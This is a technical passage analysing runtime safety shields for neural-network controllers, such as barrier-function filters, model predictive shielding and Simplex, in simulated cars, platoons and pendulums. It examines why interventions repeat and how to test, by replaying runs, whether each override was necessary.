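If α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ 2h/w − 2. At 40 metres and 10 m/s, h is 15, so the car may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². If the network outputs 2 m/s², the shield reduces it to 1 m/s², whereas the earlier certificate rule would make the car brake. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition allows only full braking.

The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α(h) = h/2, the limit at 40 metres is −0.5 m/s², so the filter would make the car brake gently even if the network's action would only hold its speed, which the certificate rule allowed. A barrier-function filter can therefore intervene more often than Zhu and colleagues' shield while changing each action less, so intervention rates are a poor way to compare the two. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) addresses the frequent interventions with a filter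 that is guaranteed not to change the original controller's actions anywhere in a chosen region of normal operation.

The condition has to hold at every instant, but a digital controller keeps each action fixed for a whole interval. If the car kept accelerating at 1 m/s² for a full second, it would be 29.5 metres behind and closing at 11 m/s. It would need 30.25 metres to brake, so a collision would be certain. A shorter interval reduces this error, but a proof still has to account for it.

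Sometimes no action meets the condition. Suppose the designer had assumed brakes of 4 m/s² and used h = d − w²/8. At the boundary, the condition would require braking at 4 m/s², which this car cannot do. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, compute regions where safety and actuator limits cannot conflict, now or later in the run. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, made the same kind of check for a car avoiding a round obstacle. Their algorithm first proves that a safe steering angle exists in every state of the protected set, then builds a neural network filter that replaces unsafe angles. The filter reduced collisions in a driving simulator by 99.4% to 100%. The proof concerns a simplified two-wheeled model of the car, so it does not rule out the few collisions that remained.

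The software may also fail to find an allowed action in time, even when one exists. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) note that general-purpose solvers set no firm limit on the number of steps and do not distinguish a solver failure from a problem that has no solution. For filters with one linear safety condition and separate limits on each of n inputs, the paper gives an exact test of whether a solution exists. If the network's action is within the limits, the paper's algorithm finds the best safe action in at most n passes. It sets any input that would exceed its limit to that limit and spreads the remaining correction over the others.

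### Simulating the backup

The rules so far need a certificate or a barrier function that covers many states in advance. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) checks only the state the machine is about to enter. It predicts the state after the network's action, then simulates up to N steps of the backup controller from there. The machine executes the network's action if the simulated run reaches, within those N steps and without entering an unsafe state, a small set of states where the backup can keep the machine safe forever. For a quadcopter, these could be states close to hovering. Otherwise, the machine executes the backup's action.

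In the two-car model, the small set consists of states in which the cars are not touching and no longer approaching each other. Suppose again that the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s. If the rear car holds its speed for a second and then brakes, the gap shrinks to 30 metres, then to 21, 14, 9, 6 and 5 at one-second intervals, and the cars stop approaching. If it accelerates for that second and then brakes, the gap goes to 29 metres, then 18, 9, 2 and −3, which means the cars collide. The shield therefore lets the car hold its speed but blocks it from accelerating, without computing a certificate.

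The proof is again by induction. The current state has already passed the test, so the backup has a safe route from it. If the network's proposed action fails the test, the machine can take the first step of that route, and the rest of the route remains available. The shield therefore stays safe even if it treats a test that runs out of time as a failure. Simulating too few steps just makes it more cautious. With only three simulated seconds, for example, it would also have stopped the car from holding its speed.

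The part of the backup that brings the machine back to the small set needs no separate proof, because the simulation tests it each time. Bastani trained this part by reinforcement learning and verified only the linear controller that stabilises the machine at the end. In the experiment, a cart had to move to the right while keeping its pole within about 9° of upright. The network had trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe at that length even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the shield, but all of them were safe with it. When Bastani removed the learned part of the backup, the system stayed safe but the cart hardly moved.

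The guarantee requires a known model without random disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a similar switching rule with a model learned from data, and its safety proof still requires no assumptions about the network.

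A backup that only brings the machine to rest can stop it from completing its task. A robot, for example, may halt at an obstacle it could have driven round. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a planner to choose the replacement action. The planner looks several steps ahead and picks the plan with the highest expected reward among those in which every state passes the backup test. If it finds no such plan, the shield uses the ordinary backup. On 13 benchmarks, this shield intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and the system earned 29% more reward. These gains come partly from training, during which the network also learned from the planner's actions. The planner's computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

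### Simplex and the danger of looking ahead

The idea of combining an untrusted controller with a trusted one is older than neural controllers. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between a high-performing but unverified controller and a simple safety controller. Aerospace engineers usually call such systems runtime assurance. Zhu and colleagues' shield and model predictive shielding both follow this pattern but use different rules for when to switch.

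One common decision rule simulates the *untrusted* controller for a fixed time and lets it continue if the simulation shows no violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is not safe. In its example, the safety controller can stay in the starting state forever, but the untrusted controller moves to a second state, from which both controllers crash. A one-step simulation finds no violation, so the decision module allows the move, and the crash becomes unavoidable. Simulating for longer does not solve the problem in general, because an unavoidable crash can still lie beyond the end of the simulation.

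The remedy is to switch to the safety controller before the system leaves a set of states in which that controller can keep it. The same induction as before then applies. But that set is hard to compute, so for most of their tests Miller and colleagues used the common rule, which checks only for unsafe states. They simulated vehicles and aircraft following a leader at close range, and often found situations where this rule allowed a violation.

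Even a correct switching rule can be needlessly restrictive. In a second example, the untrusted controller repeatedly moves to another state and back without ever crashing. The safety controller would crash if it took over in that other state, so the decision module never lets the untrusted controller move, which keeps the system safe but makes every intervention unnecessary.

### What the shields prevented and what they cost

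Zhu and colleagues tested their shields on fifteen simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. Without a shield, seven of the networks never failed, and the other eight failed 805 times in total. With the shields, they observed no failures. The proof already implies this result for any simulator that follows the model, so the experiment mainly confirms that the implementation works. The table lists six of the systems to show the range of benefits and drawbacks. Its last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle into a steady state.

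| System | State variables | Failures without shield | Extra running time | Network with shield | Backup alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Suspension | 4 | 0 | 8.71% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 371 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

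The shield increased running time by 2.03% to 21.31%, with a median of 5.23%. Much of this increase comes from checking, which the shield does at every step. In the suspension system, the shield added 8.71% to the running time without ever intervening. Evaluating a polynomial at every step may explain more of the oscillator's high overhead than its many interventions, which are the explanation Zhu and colleagues give. The interventions made up less than 2% of the oscillator's decisions, and a polynomial of degree four in 18 variables can have 7,315 terms. In a separate experiment with the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from four to eight increased the overhead from 6.97% to 26.85%.

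Shi and colleagues compared their threshold shields with Zhu and colleagues' polynomial shields on eight systems. Both kinds of shield removed every observed violation. The threshold shields added 1.28 seconds of running time on average, compared with 2.76 seconds for the polynomial shields, and used 0.85 MB of additional memory instead of 3.34 MB. For the four-car platoon, the times were 2.16 and 5.47 seconds. The threshold shields save considerable time and memory, but they lack the proof for the combined system that the polynomial shields provide.

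Both take little computation compared with some shields that check logical specifications. Corsi and colleagues ran such a shield at every step, which made their controllers 31 to 40 times slower, though it changed at most 11% of actions. They propose proving in advance that the network is safe in parts of its input space and running the shield only elsewhere. In their two-dimensional world, this left about 60,000 regions that still needed the shield. Checking whether an input was in one of them was also slow, so they merged the regions into larger groups.

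Replacing the network entirely with the verified backup would reduce performance. In all fifteen of Zhu and colleagues' systems, the shielded network settled faster than the backup alone. CartPole settled in 681 steps with the shielded network and 1,913 with the backup, or about 7 seconds against 19. For the DC motor, the difference was only 0.3 steps, so the backup alone would do almost as well. A linear formula can prevent a fall but still perform the task poorly. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently.

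The advantage nearly disappears in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. Their networks took 13.3 steps on average to settle without a shield and 23.6 with one, while the backup alone took 25.1. They probably defined a steady state differently from Zhu and colleagues, whose CartPole system alone took hundreds of steps, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Shi and colleagues describe the slowdown as a tradeoff for safety. But their shields intervened only about once in every three runs, so each intervention would have to add more than 30 steps on average. They do not explain how so few interventions could add so many steps.

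## Why one correction is often followed by another

One intervention is sometimes enough to keep a run safe, but it can also be the first of many. In the four-car platoon tested by Zhu and colleagues, 8 runs failed without a shield, and 8 interventions prevented all of those failures. The eight-car platoon had 40 failing runs without a shield and needed 1,080 interventions.

### From counts to rates

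Each system made 5 million decisions over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The table covers the eight systems whose networks failed at least once. The shield never intervened in the other seven.

| System | Failing runs without shield | Interventions with shield | Intervention rate | Interventions per failing run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 0.00016% | 1.0 |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 0.0037% | 1.0 |
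| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 0.0013% | 1.1 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 0.0013% | 1.8 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 0.0047% | 3.9 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 0.022% | 27 |
| CartPole | 47 | 1,799 | 0.036% | 38 |
| Filtered oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 1.9% | 253 |

Interventions are a small share of all decisions in every case. The last column shows how unevenly they are spread, but it divides a count from the shielded runs by a count from the unshielded ones, and the two sets of runs follow different trajectories. Shi and colleagues point out that an intervention changes the system's path, which may then lead to violations that the network alone would never have encountered. Some interventions may also occur in runs that would have ended safely anyway. The figure of 27 is therefore not the average number of corrections in a run that would have crashed, and a handful of runs could account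 for most of the 1,080.

In a run where the shield never intervenes, the network does exactly what it would have done alone. The shield must therefore intervene at least once from every starting state where the network alone would fail. If the shielded and unshielded runs of the four-car platoon began from the same states, the shield must have intervened exactly once in each of the 8 runs that failed without it, and never in the others. In that case, a correction lasting a hundredth of a second was enough to prevent each failure.

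One of Shi and colleagues' results doesn't fit this rule. Their second pendulum failed in 166 of 1,000 runs without a shield, yet their own shield prevented every failure with only 120 interventions. Different random starting states could explain a small gap but could hardly explain a gap of 46, so the failures and interventions were probably counted differently.

### Why the next action is unsafe too

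Zhu and colleagues report that the eight-car network kept proposing unsafe actions until the platoon reached states it could handle, but they do not explain why one correction was not enough.

One correction often follows another partly because each step is so short. At 0.01 seconds per step, 27 interventions in a row last about a quarter of a second. A car braking at 2 m/s² loses only 0.02 m/s per step, so it needs 500 steps to remove a closing speed of 10 m/s. Miller and colleagues give inertia as a reason why a backup controller that takes over too late may be unable to prevent a violation. Inertia also means that a backup that takes over in time may have to stay in control for a while. The number of interventions depends on the length of the step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the same quarter of a second of braking would count as about three interventions.

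The network has no record of the override, and one short correction leaves the state almost unchanged. Networks of this kind are continuous functions, so a slightly different state produces a slightly different action. If the network's action exceeds the permitted limit by 0.5 and each correction reduces that excess by at most 0.02, the shield has to intervene at least 25 times before it can accept the network's action. One correction is enough only if the network's action was barely over the limit, or if the backup's action is strong enough to move the system a long way in one step. Zhu and colleagues do not say which of these applied to the four-car platoon.

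The backup controller also has no duty to take the system away from the edge of the certified set, since it only has to keep the certificate's value E from rising. In the two-car model, where E = w²/4 − d + 1 for a closing speed w and a gap d, braking leaves E unchanged. Holding the speed for a second raises E by w, and accelerating raises it by 2w + 2. Since E must not exceed zero, the shield accepts acceleration only if

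E ≤ −(2w + 2).

At 10 m/s this means E must be −22 or lower. Braking never lowers E, so it helps only by reducing w. If a network proposes acceleration at E = 0, the shield will reject it at 10 m/s, 8 m/s, 6 m/s and so on down to zero.

The network may also have had little training on the states just inside the edge. Zhu and colleagues trained their networks before building the shields, so the networks were never trained to take over from a backup controller. For example, training may rarely have included situations where the car is very close to the one in front but already braking hard, because the network alone would have crashed or never come so close. This explanation is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues did not report how often the training runs visited the states in which the shield later intervened.

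There is better evidence that the network itself makes a large difference. Shi and colleagues tested two networks on the same CartPole task with the same safety limits, using shields built with both their own method and Zhu and colleagues' method.

| CartPole network | Failing runs | Interventions, Zhu and colleagues' method | Interventions, Shi and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller | 47 | 1,941 | 1,133 |
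| Ten times larger | 96 | 826 | 690 |

The larger network failed twice as often as the smaller one but needed fewer interventions with either shield. With one method, interventions per failing run were 41 for the smaller network and 9 for the larger; with the other, they were 24 and 7. A network's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how long the shield must keep correcting it. The comparison does not completely isolate the network's effect, because both methods fitted part of the shield to the network it protected. But the two shields used different backups and switching rules, and both needed many more corrections per failing run for the smaller network, so the repetition is not specific to polynomial certificates.

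### A network that always accelerates

The two-car model shows how corrections can go on forever. Suppose the network proposes to accelerate in every state, which a badly chosen reward for closing the gap might teach it. The cars start 4 metres apart at equal speeds. Without a shield they collide after two seconds. With one, they go through the following cycle:

| Closing speed now | Gap now | If the car accelerates | What the shield does |
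| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m/s | 4 m | 2 m/s at 3 m, can still brake in time | accepts |
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 4 m/s at 0 m, a collision | brakes |
| 0 m/s | 2 m | 2 m/s at 1 m, too late to brake | brakes |
| −2 m/s | 3 m | 0 m/s at 4 m, can still brake in time | accepts |

After four seconds the cars are back where they started. They never touch, and the shield intervenes at half of all steps. One failing run of 5,000 steps therefore has 2,500 interventions, each preventing a crash that this network would otherwise cause within two seconds.

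Each accepted proposal adds 2 m/s to the closing speed, and each correction removes at most 2 m/s. If the shield accepted more than half of the proposals in the long run, the closing speed would grow without limit and the cars would collide. Any shield that protects this network must therefore have a long-run intervention rate of at least 50%. The network and the strength of the brakes determine this minimum, so a larger certified set would not lower it.

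A gentler shield can intervene even more often. At a gap of 2 metres and equal speeds, the car could also hold its speed safely. A shield that substitutes the safe action closest to the network's proposed action would therefore hold the speed instead of braking. The state would then stay the same, so the network would propose acceleration again and the shield would intervene at every step from then on. The ride would be smooth, with an intervention rate close to 100%.

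If the cars start further apart, a longer series of corrections comes before the cycle. From 100 metres and equal speeds, the network accelerates for seven seconds, until the cars are 51 metres apart and closing at 14 m/s. The shield then brakes eight times in a row. The first seven corrections bring the closing speed to zero at a gap of 2 metres, and the eighth starts to widen the gap. The shield then accepts the network's action again for two seconds before the next pair of corrections.

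Suppose instead that the network always holds its speed, and that its car starts at 10 m/s, 40 metres behind the car in front. The shield accepts the network's first action, corrects the next three, accepts one more and corrects another two. By then the cars are 1 metre apart at equal speeds, where holding the speed is safe, so the shield never intervenes again. Like the first network's actions, this network's actions don't depend at all on the car in front. The corrections end because they bring the car to a state where the network's usual action happens to be safe. Zhu and colleagues' account of the eight-car platoon fits this second network.

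### Chattering

Control engineers call this kind of rapid alternation chattering. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) defines it as frequent but finite jumps in a signal, or in a controller's mode, over a given time. The paper attributes it to a performance controller that is designed without regard to safety and keeps returning to the region where the safety controller has to take over. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes the same sequence for safety filters. A controller approaches a limit, the filter overrides the controller and pushes the system back, and the controller approaches the limit again.

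Repeated corrections are likely in platoons because a controller rewarded for small gaps earns the most reward at the edge of the recoverable set. Each correction moves the vehicle away from that edge and lowers the reward, and the network has learned to respond by closing the gap again.

Chattering wears out brakes and motors, and it can also weaken the safety proof, which relies on a model of the system and bounds on the model's errors. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* warns that those bounds may not hold for rapid input changes if the engineers did not allow for them when fitting the model. A shield that alternates between full acceleration and full braking may therefore take the machine into conditions where the model was never tested.

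*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites the chattering of safety filters as one reason to prefer the Simplex architecture on small real-time computers. But Simplex also switches between two controllers, so it can oscillate too. Rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller would keep it stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore imposes a dwell time, which keeps the safe controller active until the system has had time to settle.

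A dwell time reduces switching but does not necessarily lower the intervention rate. If each override in the two-car model must last at least four seconds, and the network still always accelerates, the cars first drift apart to 20 metres and then come together again. The pattern repeats every 16 seconds and contains two spells of braking, compared with four in the same period without the dwell time. The shield still brakes for 8 of the 16 seconds, so the intervention rate stays at 50%.

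Zhu and colleagues' totals do not distinguish long spells of backup control from frequent switching. The 1,080 interventions in the eight-car platoon could be 40 spells of 27 steps or hundreds of separate corrections. They describe one unsafe proposal following directly on another, which suggests that the backup stays in control for several steps at a time. The oscillator seems closer to frequent switching, because the network often drove the output signal back and forth across the safety limit and the shield had to step in each time. To tell the two patterns apart, an experimenter would have to record how many steps each spell lasted and how soon the next one began.

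### When one car's braking disturbs the next

In a platoon, corrections can also repeat because a shield that makes one car brake changes the situation for the car behind. In the earlier run from 100 metres, the second car brakes for eight seconds in a row. If a third car were travelling at the same speed when the braking began, and held that speed, it would end up 64 metres closer to the second car and closing at 16 m/s. The third car therefore has to brake too, and a shield must intervene if its controller does not brake in time.

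A classic question in platoon control is whether such a disturbance fades or grows as it moves down the line. A platoon is string stable if the disturbance does not grow from car to car. Suppose each car's error is 1.2 times that of the car ahead. The third follower's error is then 1.7 times the original, and the seventh's is 3.6 times. If the ratio were 0.8 instead, the seventh follower's error would be about a fifth of the original.

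*Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon* (Shaham and Padır, 2024) reviews earlier findings on string stability. Cars that use linear controllers and keep a constant distance can be string unstable, whether each car responds only to the car ahead or also to the car behind, and disturbances are amplified more as the number of cars grows. Linear controllers can avoid the problem by keeping a constant time gap, so that the distance grows with speed. But the time gap is commonly at least 1.8 seconds, or 54 metres at 30 m/s, and platoons are largely meant to let cars drive closer together than that. Cars that share their planned movements by radio can be string stable at shorter distances.

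Shaham and Padır trained a neural controller for platoons with constant distances between vehicles and tried to prove that errors would die out. Their algorithm found a proof for up to three vehicles but none for longer platoons, even after 1,000 rounds of training and about 18 hours. They still tested the controller on four small model cars and 100 simulated ones. Their method has no shield, so their results do not show how string instability affects interventions.

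Zhu and colleagues' results do not settle why one correction is often followed by another, either. When the number of cars rose from four to eight, interventions rose 135-fold, with five times as many failing runs and 27 times as many interventions per failing run. Having more gaps to watch cannot explain this alone, because if each gap caused trouble independently and equally often, doubling the number of cars would roughly double the interventions. Each episode of trouble must also have become much longer or more likely to recur.

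Amplification down the line of cars could have contributed, but it is too slow to explain an unsafe proposal at the next step. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, a gap changes by only one centimetre in 0.01 seconds, so a disturbance needs many steps to pass from one car to the next. It could cause another series of corrections some seconds after the first, for example when the effect of the third car's braking reaches the sixth.

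The eight-car network may also simply have been worse at its task. It had the same size as the four-car network and almost the same training time, 1,165 seconds against 1,160, although it had twice as many state variables to deal with. The shields differed as well: the eight-car backup used one formula where the four-car backup had four. And because a single shield guarded the whole platoon, one dangerous gap was enough for the backup to replace the commands to every car, including those that were driving safely. (Platoons in which each vehicle has its own shield behave differently.)

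Measuring the effect of string stability would require recording which gap triggered each intervention and checking whether the trigger moves down the line. Comparing platoons of different lengths, with the same controller in each car, would also separate the effect of length from that of training. Zhu and colleagues report neither, so a link between string instability and repeated interventions remains a reasonable guess.

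### Two totals for the same platoon

The figure of 1,080 is itself uncertain. In a separate experiment on how the degree of the certificate affects the shield, Zhu and colleagues report 37,990 interventions for the eight-car platoon at degree four. The main results also used certificates of degree up to four. The two other systems in that experiment show the same kind of gap:

| System | Interventions, main results | Interventions, degree experiment at degree four | Ratio |
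| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-car platoon | 1,080 | 37,990 | 35 |
| Self-driving car | 236 | 128,851 | 546 |
| Pendulum | 65 | 40,542 | 624 |

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) report both sets of figures in the published conference version but do not explain the difference. They may have retrained the networks, changed the starting states or counted differently. More runs alone cannot explain the difference, because they would have raised all three counts by about the same factor. Larger networks are also an unlikely explanation, because Zhu and colleagues used them when they changed the task and described them as larger than those in the preceding experiments, which include the one on degrees.

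Later tests by Shi and colleagues support the smaller figures for two of the systems. With certificates of degree four, they counted 50 interventions for a pendulum and 147 for a self-driving car, close to the 65 and 236 of the main results. An exact match was unlikely because they trained new networks and used somewhat different safety limits. They did not test an eight-car platoon. For four cars, they counted 18 interventions and 7 failing runs, so even there the average was more than one intervention per failing run.

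If 37,990 is the correct number of interventions and the number of decisions was the same, the intervention rate for eight cars was 0.76% instead of 0.022%, or about 38 interventions in an average run instead of one. Both counts are far higher than the 40 failing runs, but the length of a typical series of corrections could be very different depending on which count is right.

The discrepancy also affects what one can conclude from the changed tasks. After Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the old network failed in 77 runs and the new shield intervened 8,748 times. Compared with the 65 interventions in the main results, this suggests that the network repeats the same error at every step because of the added weight. Yet the degree experiment reports 40,542 interventions for the original pendulum, so by that count the heavier one seems to need fewer corrections. The self-driving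 car needed 108,320 interventions once it had an obstacle to avoid, which is far more than the 236 in the main results but fewer than the 128,851 in the degree experiment.

Comparisons within the degree experiment are more reliable, provided that only the degree changed. Raising the degree from two to four reduced the eight-car platoon's interventions by 14%, from 43,952 to 37,990. Raising it from four to eight reduced interventions by 24% for the pendulum and 4% for the self-driving car. The more flexible certificates removed some interventions but left most of them. This fits Zhu and colleagues' view that the network is the main cause, though the higher-degree certificates may still have excluded many recoverable states.

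## How to tell whether an intervened state was truly unsafe

Zhu and colleagues attribute the shield's repeated corrections in the eight-car platoon to the network, on the grounds that every state in which the shield intervened was unsafe. Whether this shows that the shield was not at fault depends on what "unsafe" means. The word can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own test.

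### Four claims in one word

| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The specification forbids the state, for example because two cars are touching. | Compare the state with the specification. |
| No controller could still avoid a violation, either from the current state or from the one the proposed action leads to. | Compute the exact set of recoverable states and look the state up. |
| This particular network would cause a violation if nothing stopped it. | Restart the simulation from that state with the shield switched off. |
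| The shield has no proof that the next state is safe. | Evaluate the certificate at the next state. |

For a shield like Zhu and colleagues', two of these claims don't help in judging a particular intervention. The first is always false because a working shield never lets the system reach a forbidden state. The fourth is always true because the shield intervenes only when a proof is missing.

The second claim can be about the current state or about the state that the proposed action would have led to. The current state always lies in the certified set, so it is recoverable as long as the model is right, but the state after the proposed action may not be. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines minimum interference using the state after the proposed action.

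In a model without an opponent, a network that enters an unrecoverable state will crash, since every controller would crash from there. But a crash does not prove that the state was unrecoverable, because a better controller might have avoided it.

It is easy to confuse failing to prove a state safe with the state being unsafe. Zhu and colleagues say only that they lack a proof of safety when their shield's certificate is positive. Shi and colleagues, describing that shield, write that entering the next state in this case "can inevitably make the system unsafe".

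Testing the second claim properly requires the exact recoverable set, which is infeasible to compute for the sixteen variables of the eight-car platoon. A test that takes less computation is to search for a sequence of actions that would have kept the system safe. If the search finds one, the state was recoverable. If it finds none, the state may be unrecoverable, or the search may have missed a safe sequence. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) applies this idea to simulated crashes, rerunning the last moments with a modified driving policy to see whether the car could have avoided the crash.

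*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that samples candidate action sequences at each step of runtime to look for a safe one. The filter is designed to override the controller only when a safe sequence is unlikely to exist. A parameter ε sets how restrictive the filter may be.

Purely random sampling would work badly near the edge of the recoverable set, where a good shield makes most of its interventions. In the two-car model, suppose the gap is 26 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s. Of the 243 possible action sequences for the next five seconds, only continuous braking avoids a collision. Three hundred random draws would miss that sequence 29% of the time, and the state would wrongly appear unrecoverable.

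### A necessary override and a needless one

The two-car model is small enough to check every claim by hand. If the closing speed w is positive, a gap of d metres is recoverable when d > w²/4. Otherwise, it is recoverable when d > 0.

Suppose two cars are 2 metres apart at equal speeds, and the network controlling the rear car always proposes to accelerate. The state is recoverable because the rear car could hold its speed, but accelerating would make a collision unavoidable. Without the override, the rear car would hit the one in front after two seconds. The override is therefore necessary, even though the state is recoverable.

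A needless override requires a more cautious shield. Suppose the certified set contains only states with d > w²/4 + 3 when w is positive, and d > 3 otherwise. Braking never leads out of this set, so the set is valid, with a 3-metre margin. Suppose also that the gap is 6 metres, the closing speed is 2 m/s, and the network holds its speed while the gap is more than 5 metres and brakes otherwise. Holding the speed leads to a gap of 4 metres, but the shield requires more than 4, so it brakes. Without the shield, the network would have held its speed once and then braked, reaching equal speeds at a gap of 3 metres before dropping back, so it would never have crashed.

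Whether the override was necessary depends on which network is driving. In the same state and with the same shield, a network that always holds its speed would propose the same action, but without intervention it would crash after three seconds, so the override would now count as necessary.

| Network | Gap and closing speed | Is the next state recoverable? | Network left alone | Override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
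| Always accelerates | 2 m, 0 m/s | no | crashes after 2 s | necessary |
| Holds speed above 5 m, otherwise brakes | 6 m, 2 m/s | yes | never crashes | needless |
| Always holds speed | 6 m, 2 m/s | yes | crashes after 3 s | necessary, but 2 s early |

In the last row, a shield using the exact recoverable set would have let the network hold its speed for two more seconds and intervened at a gap of 2 metres. The cautious shield intervenes earlier, but its intervention still counts as necessary because this network would have needed one eventually. A high share of necessary interventions is therefore good evidence that the network is unsafe on its own, but weak evidence that the certified set is large enough.

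### Replaying an intervention

To find out whether an intervention was necessary, an experimenter can rerun history without it. Developers of self-driving cars use similar simulations to ask what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. For a shield, the procedure is:

1. Run the shielded system and save the complete state at each intervention, including any memory the controller has and the state of the random number generator.
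2. Restart from the saved state with the shield disabled, and execute the action that the network proposed.
3. Let the network continue until a violation occurs or the run reaches a horizon fixed in advance.
4. If the system has random disturbances, repeat the replay with new disturbances, say 20 times.
5. Record whether a violation occurred in each replay, and when.

The share of replays that end in a violation estimates the share of interventions that were necessary. The test requires a simulator, and errors in the simulator can make the estimate wrong, but it doesn't require a certificate or access to the network's weights.

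Checking the first intervention in a run does not require a saved state. The network chose every action before it, so up to that point the shielded run is identical to an unshielded one with the same starting state and disturbances. The intervention was necessary if the unshielded run fails and needless if it ends safely. Later interventions require a replay from a saved state, because the shield has already moved the system onto a different path.

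Checking interventions by replaying them would take a modest amount of computation. For the eight-car platoon, replaying all 1,080 interventions for a full 5,000 steps each would take at most 5.4 million steps, about as many as the original experiment. The oscillator's 93,703 interventions would take up to 469 million steps, but a random sample would be enough in that case.

Researchers can also use the same saved state to compare replacement actions. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, compares several responses at one decision point, such as a warning, a request for approval or a block, and picks the least disruptive one that prevents the harm. For the car 2 metres behind another at equal speeds, holding the speed and braking both prevent the crash, so some intervention was necessary, but it did not have to be braking.

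#### How long to run the replay

A replay with too short a horizon misses violations that occur after it ends. After one second, the network that always accelerates still has a gap of 1 metre, so a one-second replay would wrongly suggest that the override was unnecessary.

With a long horizon, the replay may pick up failures unrelated to the intervention. The eight-car network failed in 4% of unshielded runs. If it fails about as often from states where the shield intervenes needlessly, full-length replays would make roughly 4% of those interventions look necessary. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* similarly restarts only shortly before a crash, because going back further could change the car's whole trajectory.

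Some tests have a natural stopping point. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) let a simulated ball carry out one proposed action and then ten braking actions. By then the ball was at rest, and it never touched anything afterwards in the 2,500 runs they followed further. A network that keeps driving has no such stopping point, so a replay without a violation shows only that the network stayed safe up to the horizon. The end of the original run is a sensible default horizon because the counts of unshielded failures use the same limit. Reporting the share of interventions that were necessary at several horizons would be better still. If that share stops rising after a few seconds, the exact choice of horizon hardly matters.

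#### One step or for good

The procedure above disables the shield permanently to test whether this network would have caused a violation. Mootz and colleagues instead lift the filter for a single action and then hand control to the backup, which tests whether the backup could still have saved the system one step later.

The two tests can disagree in either direction. If the network that always holds its speed is at a gap of 6 metres, disabling the shield for one second does no harm because the backup can still stop the car from 4 metres, but disabling it permanently leads to a crash. The reverse can happen if a car is 52 metres behind another, closing at 10 m/s, and its backup brakes at only 1 m/s² and so needs 50 metres. If the network holds its speed for a second, the gap shrinks to 42 metres, which is too short for the backup to prevent a collision. But a network that then brakes at 2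 m/s² needs only 25 metres and avoids the collision. A paper that reports necessary interventions should therefore specify which test it used.

#### How sure the result is

With random disturbances, the same intervention can be necessary in some replays and needless in others. If 10 of 20 replays end in a violation, the estimated probability of a violation is 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Averaging these probabilities over all interventions gives the expected share that were necessary, so there is no need to classify each one.

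A bigger problem is that successive corrections start from almost the same state, so 27 in a row are closer to one observation than to 27. Suppose an experimenter samples 400 interventions and finds that 74% were necessary. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points, which is too narrow if many came from the same sequence of corrections. If all 1,080 platoon interventions proved necessary, treating them as independent would put the needless share below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If those interventions came from 40 runs and each run counted once, the limit would be about 7%.

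The remedy is to sample whole runs. When Mootz and colleagues set their filter's threshold, they similarly take only one unsafe action from each episode and average the filter's error rate over episodes.

### The 100% and the 74%

Zhu and colleagues report that every intervened state in the eight-car platoon was unsafe, but they don't explain how they established this. Neither the specification nor the certificate is enough to show whether those states were unsafe, and nobody can compute the exact recoverable set of such a large system. The most natural reading is therefore that the network would have caused a crash from those states.

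The first intervention in a run is needless if the network alone would have finished safely. So if all 1,080 interventions were necessary, they all occurred in the roughly 40 runs that would have failed without the shield. The figure of 27 interventions per failing run would then be a true average rather than just a ratio of two separate counts. The logs could be used to check whether the interventions were confined to those runs, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how they were distributed.

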